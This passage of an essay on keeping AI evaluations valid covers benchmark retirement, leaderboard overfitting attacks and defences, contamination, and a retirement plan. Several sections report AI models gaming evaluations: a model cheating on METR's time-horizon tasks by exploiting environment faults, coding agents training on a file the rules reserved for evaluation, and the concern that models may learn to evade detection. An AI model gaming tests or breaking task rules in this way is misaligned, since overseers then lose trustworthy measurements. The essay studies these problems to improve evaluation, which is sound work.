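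If a new test is impossible because the model is gone or no sound evaluation exists, the company should mark the decision as unsupported. The decision could still have been right, but nobody may cite it as a precedent or reuse it for a later model. If the model is still in service, someone has to decide again using other evidence.

The company may also keep the decision and explain why in writing. This is reasonable if the fault could only have made the company too cautious. For example, if it added safeguards because contamination had inflated a score, the safeguards didn't reduce safety. Keeping the decision is also reasonable if other tests, unaffected by the fault, were enough to justify it. It isn't enough for the company to say it has no reason to think the result would change, because the faulty test was supposed to provide the evidence.

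A company can't do any of this unless it knows which decisions used which evaluation. It should record the name and version of every evaluation behind a release, just as it would keep an inventory of where it uses a cipher. OpenAI says that its evaluations inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding what safeguards a model needs, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. But neither of its posts on SWE-bench mentions a past decision that it reconsidered. It may have reviewed some privately, or found that none depended on these scores, but outsiders can't tell.

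### Why owners keep old tests

San Joaquin and colleagues note that a benchmark's creators may also resist its retirement, to protect their earlier work, software and reputations. Some old benchmarks survive because people associate them with famous models, as they associate the image collection ImageNet with AlexNet, an influential early image-recognition system. No regulator requires anyone to check whether a benchmark still works, so the easiest course is to keep using it.

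A company may also be too ready to retire a test if its scores have stopped rising or a competitor has overtaken it, and an audit that discredits the test would give the company an excuse. People outside the company should therefore take part in the decision, whether the company wants to keep the test or drop it.

There are good arguments for keeping an old evaluation. A long series of scores shows change over time, which a new test cannot do until it has its own history. Every replacement also has undiscovered faults, and those in SWE-bench Pro were worse than expected. People can still use a flawed test to answer an easier question than the one they started with. Brand and Denain argued that very high scores on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized bugs in Python projects. Contamination weakens that argument, but a model that scores 10% is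 still probably bad at programming.

Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but continues to run it, much as NIST gives old algorithms a legacy-use status. The owner of a retired benchmark could similarly let people use it to compare new models with older ones, as long as the label appears beside every score, but not to support new claims about safety.

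## Keeping a new evaluation valid when its users adapt to it

A new evaluation begins to lose value as soon as developers receive scores from it. They keep changes that raise the score and drop changes that lower it, and some of the changes they keep help only with that test's questions. This can happen even when developers don't intend to cheat. Hiding the questions doesn't fully prevent it, because every score depends on the hidden answers and so reveals a little about them. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes the same problem in an automated search, where a language model writes programs and their scores determine which ones are kept.

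### How scores give away the answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how someone with no skill can climb a leaderboard. Suppose a competition has 1,000 hidden yes/no questions. A participant submits 100 lists of random answers and sees the score of each.

1. A random list gets 500 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16.
2. The participant keeps the lists that scored above 500 and reverses every answer in those that scored below it, so a list with 490 right answers becomes one with 510. The average distance from 500 is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 12.6 answers. Each list is now right on about 51.26% of the questions.
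3. The participant takes a majority vote of the 100 lists on each question. The number of right votes averages 51.26, with a standard deviation of 5, so the average is a quarter of a standard deviation above an even split. The majority is therefore right about 60% of the time.

The combined list scores about 600 out of 1,000, but on new questions it would get only half right. If n is the number of questions and k is the number of submissions, with k much smaller than n, the apparent accuracy is about

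1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n).

Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them. That leaves about 50 lists in the vote, and the same calculation gives about 57%. They prove that, with probability 2/3, the gain is at least proportional to √(k/n), but they don't give the constant, so both figures are consistent with their result. In their simulation with 4,000 leaderboard questions and 8,000 others, the combined list clearly beat chance on the leaderboard questions and stayed close to 50% on the others.

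Rounding scores to the nearest whole percent would hardly slow the attack. It still works if each reported score is within 1/√n of the true one, which is 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 questions.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a remedy called the Ladder, which gives participants a new score only when they beat their previous best by a set margin. With a margin of 2 points, someone whose best score is 70% sees 70% again after submissions that score 64% or 71.5%. The Ladder also rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin. Since a score can rise by 2 points at most 50 times, participants learn little about the answers however often they submit.

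With the right margin, the error in the best reported score for k submissions and n questions is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so the bound depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm. The proof allows participants any strategy, but it assumes that the questions are drawn independently from one source and that each team has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

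Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n). Hardt (2017) came closer to that limit in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, with a randomised Ladder whose error shrinks as n^(−0.4). Halving the error takes about 8 times as many questions with the original Ladder, 5.7 times as many with the randomised one and 4 times as many at the theoretical limit.

These guarantees are weak for small tests. For 100 submissions to a 1,000-question test, the original bound allows an error of about 33 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. The Ladder did much better in practice. Under the simulated attack, its scores stayed within the range expected from chance. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a competition on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, and the top ten hardly changed. So it did little harm to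 honest participants, although that competition had shown little overfitting to begin with.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method called Thresholdout. The developer has a training set, and the evaluation's owner keeps a hidden set, or holdout, from the same source. Thresholdout compares a model's accuracy on the two sets. If the figures are close, the developer learns only that they agree. If they differ, the developer gets the hidden-set figure with random noise added. For example, a developer whose model scores 81% in training and 80% on the hidden set would be told only that the figures agree, while one whose model scores 90% and 78% might receive 77%.

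The number of queries the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of times it detects overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size. The owner therefore has to count those detections and stop answering at the limit. The guarantee also requires the practice and hidden questions to be drawn independently from the same source. AI developers usually train on text from many places, so a benchmark owner would have to write one large pool of questions, publish a random part for practice and hide the rest.

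Dwork and colleagues also analyse a stricter version that answers only yes or no. Twenty such answers can come in about a million different sequences. For a model chosen without seeing any scores, the chance that its score on 1,000 questions is off by more than 10 points is at most about 4 in a billion. Multiplying this by the million possible sequences gives an upper limit of about 0.4% for a model chosen after seeing any 20 answers.

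Feedback this limited may be enough to develop a good model. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, told AI research agents only whether each submission had beaten the best so far. Across eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 test examples, at most 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the reported accuracy was guaranteed, at 95% confidence, to be within 2.4 points of the true accuracy for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh. These margins are narrow enough to be useful, unlike the 33 points above.

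### What limits on feedback do not protect against

Both methods control only what people learn from scores, so they can't help if a model has seen the answers elsewhere. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that BART, a small and fairly old language model, scored 92% on MMLU after training on public test questions, while the best model on the leaderboard scored 80.9%.

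These guarantees don't correct bad labels either. They ensure that the reported score is close to the score the model would get on more questions from the same source, marked in the same way. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, both scores will be wrong in the same way. The guarantees also don't distinguish an honest pass from one that a model obtained by exploiting the scorer. Even if an owner had run SWE-bench Verified behind a perfect Ladder, the benchmark's unfair tests would still have rejected correct solutions.

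A hidden test also doesn't enforce the rules of a task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), AI coding agents built prediction models, and some agents trained their models on a labelled file that the rules reserved for evaluation. Those runs scored between 0.786 and 0.829 on a hidden test that none of them had seen, compared with 0.770 for the best run that followed the rules. The extra data had made the models better at the test, so the scores look like honest improvement, and the owner has to inspect what the agents did to catch the violation.

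The Ladder also gives less protection when a benchmark reports several scores. A model that isn't the best overall may still be the best at mathematics, or at some combination of mathematics and coding, so many more submissions count as improvements and receive new information. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks with five to ten task scores each. They measured how often the attacker ranked first on the reused questions but not on separate ones. This happened in 95% of trials when the leaderboard showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks, and in 49% when it showed only new records in the overall score.

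The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the other three, far more than an owner needs to allow. They show that detailed feedback is riskier, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, but those participants knew that a separate test would determine the winner. A company that advertises its position on a public leaderboard doesn't have that reason to avoid overfitting, and it can now have AI agents make thousands of submissions.

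Bertran and colleagues found that giving agents access to the test data can greatly inflate their scores. When the agents had that data and were told to maximise the score at all costs, their result on it was more than 10% better than on separate data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Because the researchers changed both the access and the instructions, this doesn't show how much of the gap came from access, the only one of the two that an evaluation's owner can control.

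### Practical measures and their costs

| Measure | What it is meant to prevent | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Models learning the answers from public text | Outsiders can't look for errors; the owner has to run the tests |
| Rotating questions | Leaks and tuning building up over years | Writing new questions of equal difficulty; scores that are harder to compare |
| Limits on submissions | Developers learning the answers from scores | Less feedback for honest developers; identity checks |
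| Delayed scores | Developers adjusting each submission to the last | Slower development |
| Fresh human attackers | Safeguards that stop only familiar attacks | High fees; results that depend on the attackers' skill |

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides the main recent evidence on whether private benchmarks last longer. It examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the top five models' scores were too close to separate reliably. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, and the paper advises benchmark owners not to rely on secrecy alone.

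Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, though. Even if secrecy made no difference, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four was highly saturated, so the study could hardly have detected a benefit. Saturation is also a different problem from contamination. Secrecy can keep answers out of training data, but it can't stop models from getting better at the task. If every model scores 98% on a private benchmark without having seen the answers, the benchmark is saturated but its scores are still valid.

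It is also hard to keep an evaluation's questions private when its owner tests a model on the developer's servers, because the developer receives the questions. Some testers withheld their private prompts from Claude Fable 5 for this reason. The owner needs either a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions or training on them, or a copy of the model to run on its own computers.

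**Rotating questions.** If the owner replaces the oldest quarter of the questions every three months, no question stays in use for more than a year. Rotation also helps detect contamination. Suppose a model gets 70% on 750 old questions and 60% on 250 new ones. The gap is nearly three times its standard error of 3.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The new questions may be harder, but the owner can check this by testing an older model that finished training before anyone wrote either set.

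*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tuned the software around AI agents on a fixed set of tasks and then introduced new ones. One tuning method, GEPA, produced large gains on the first set, but they carried over weakly or even became losses on the new tasks, which an unchanging benchmark would not have shown.

This shows that fresh questions can expose overfitting, but there is less evidence that regular rotation keeps a benchmark useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues recommend rotating hidden subsets and note that continually updated benchmarks are among those that have resisted saturation, but they didn't measure the effect of rotation. Larger tests were less saturated in their data, so an owner with money for 1,000 more questions might do just as well to put them all in one test. Making each new round harder also has limits. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max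 Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds when people repeatedly collect questions that current models get wrong.

The formula for the random-guess attack gives a rough submission limit. To keep the attacker's gain under 5 points, the owner can release about 25 scores to each developer if the test has 1,000 questions, or about 250 if it has 10,000. An attacker with a better method might gain more from the same number of scores, so a cautious owner would treat these figures as upper limits.

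Delaying scores helps because developers can't adapt to scores they haven't seen. If they submit 100 models to a 1,000-question test before the owner releases any results, all 100 scores will be within 6.4 points of the models' true ability, with 95% confidence. But the random-guess attack takes only two rounds, one to submit the 100 random lists and one to submit the combined list. Releasing scores monthly would delay the attack by only a month, so the owner still needs a submission limit.

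**Fresh human attackers.** People who haven't contributed to a safeguard's training data test it better than a fixed set of old attacks, but they are expensive. At $100 an hour, the estimated 1,736 hours that participants spent attacking Anthropic's final classifier system would cost about $174,000. A low success rate may mean that the safeguard has improved or that the new attackers were less skilled than the old ones. To separate these explanations, the owner can randomly assign some of the new attackers to the previous version of the safeguard and compare the results.

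### When the tested system exploits the scorer

The system being tested may also adapt during the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as raising a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software.

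The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is over five years of full-time work.

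Each way of counting cheating biases the success rate differently. Suppose a model solves 8 of 20 tasks honestly, fails 6 and cheats on 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if the tester leaves those tasks out. The first figure is too low if the model could have solved some of the six honestly. The second counts finding a loophole as the skill the task should measure. Leaving the tasks out avoids both assumptions but may remove the hardest tasks. In METR's case, it left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

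The best remedy is to repair the tasks and run the model on them again. Until then, the tester should publish all three figures and choose its main rule before seeing the results. If a safety decision would be the same under every rule, it can stand. Otherwise, decision-makers should treat the test as having no result and look for other evidence. METR did this when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. It relied on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI had supplied from other benchmarks.

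A later model that cheats less often may be no easier to measure. METR notes that prompts and the wording of tasks can change how often a model cheats, so a lower rate might come from different instructions. METR would also worry if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Testers can check how well they detect cheating by planting known loopholes in some tasks and recording how many of the resulting exploits they catch.

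### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination, but also makes its owner's mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, most of which outsiders had never been able to read. Making a test public isn't enough on its own, since developers used the public SWE-bench Verified for well over a year before OpenAI published its audit. Someone also needs payment or another reason to look for errors.

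Confidentiality agreements can also limit what independent testers may publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under one, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

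On balance, an owner should keep the questions secret while the test is in use and make nearly everything else public, including who paid for the test, who has seen the questions and how the owner handles cheating. Outside reviewers can examine the questions under an agreement that lets them publish error rates without the owner's approval. The owner can also release and replace a random sample of questions. If 16 of 100 released questions are flawed, the rate in the whole test is probably between 9% and 23%, which is enough to show that the test needs repair.

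The owner can publish the remaining questions when it retires the test, unless they contain dangerous information. If the owner publishes a hash of the question file at launch, anyone can later check that the questions haven't changed.

### A retirement plan written at launch

San Joaquin and colleagues want creators to plan at the start how to archive the benchmark's data and the code that produced it, and who will answer questions after its retirement. Akhtar and colleagues also want the conditions for revising or retiring a benchmark settled at the design stage. Fair conditions are easier to agree on at launch, when nobody has a score to defend yet.

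This plan is for an imaginary benchmark with 2,000 hidden yes/no questions, of which 1,000 are in use, 500 are for rotation and 500 are in reserve.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of evaluations at a named institute; a second institute takes over if the first loses its funding |
| Version | 1.0, with the versions of the questions and scoring software shown beside every score |
| Query budget | 25 scores per verified developer on the current 1,000 questions |
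| Warning signs | A model scores at least 8 points higher on old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty; reviewers confirm errors in over 2% of questions; the top five models are too close to separate; the treatment of cheating changes a model's rank |
| Review date | Every six months, and within 30 days of any warning sign |
| Reserve questions | 500 questions that the owner has never used to score a model |

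Every score a developer receives should count against its query budget, including scores for individual tasks and results from private trial runs. The developer should share one budget with all its subsidiaries and contractors, or it could get more queries by opening more accounts. A developer that uses up its budget has to wait until the evaluation's owner has replaced enough questions to justify a new budget.

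Reserve questions provide the final check. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on examples for which they have never received a score. The participant who reached 60% by combining random lists would get about 50% on the 500 reserve questions, a gap nearly four times its standard error. The owner can use each reserve question only once for this check, because publishing the result reveals information about the question.

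A missed review needs a default consequence, just as a classifier's approval lapses without a new test. The owner's website could automatically label new scores "unreviewed" after 30 days, and companies that use the benchmark for safety decisions could agree in advance not to rely on scores with that label. If a review finds a warning sign and the owner can't repair the cause within three months, the owner closes the benchmark to new submissions. The owner then runs the leading models on the reserve questions a final time, while they are still available, and archives their answers for whoever builds the next test.
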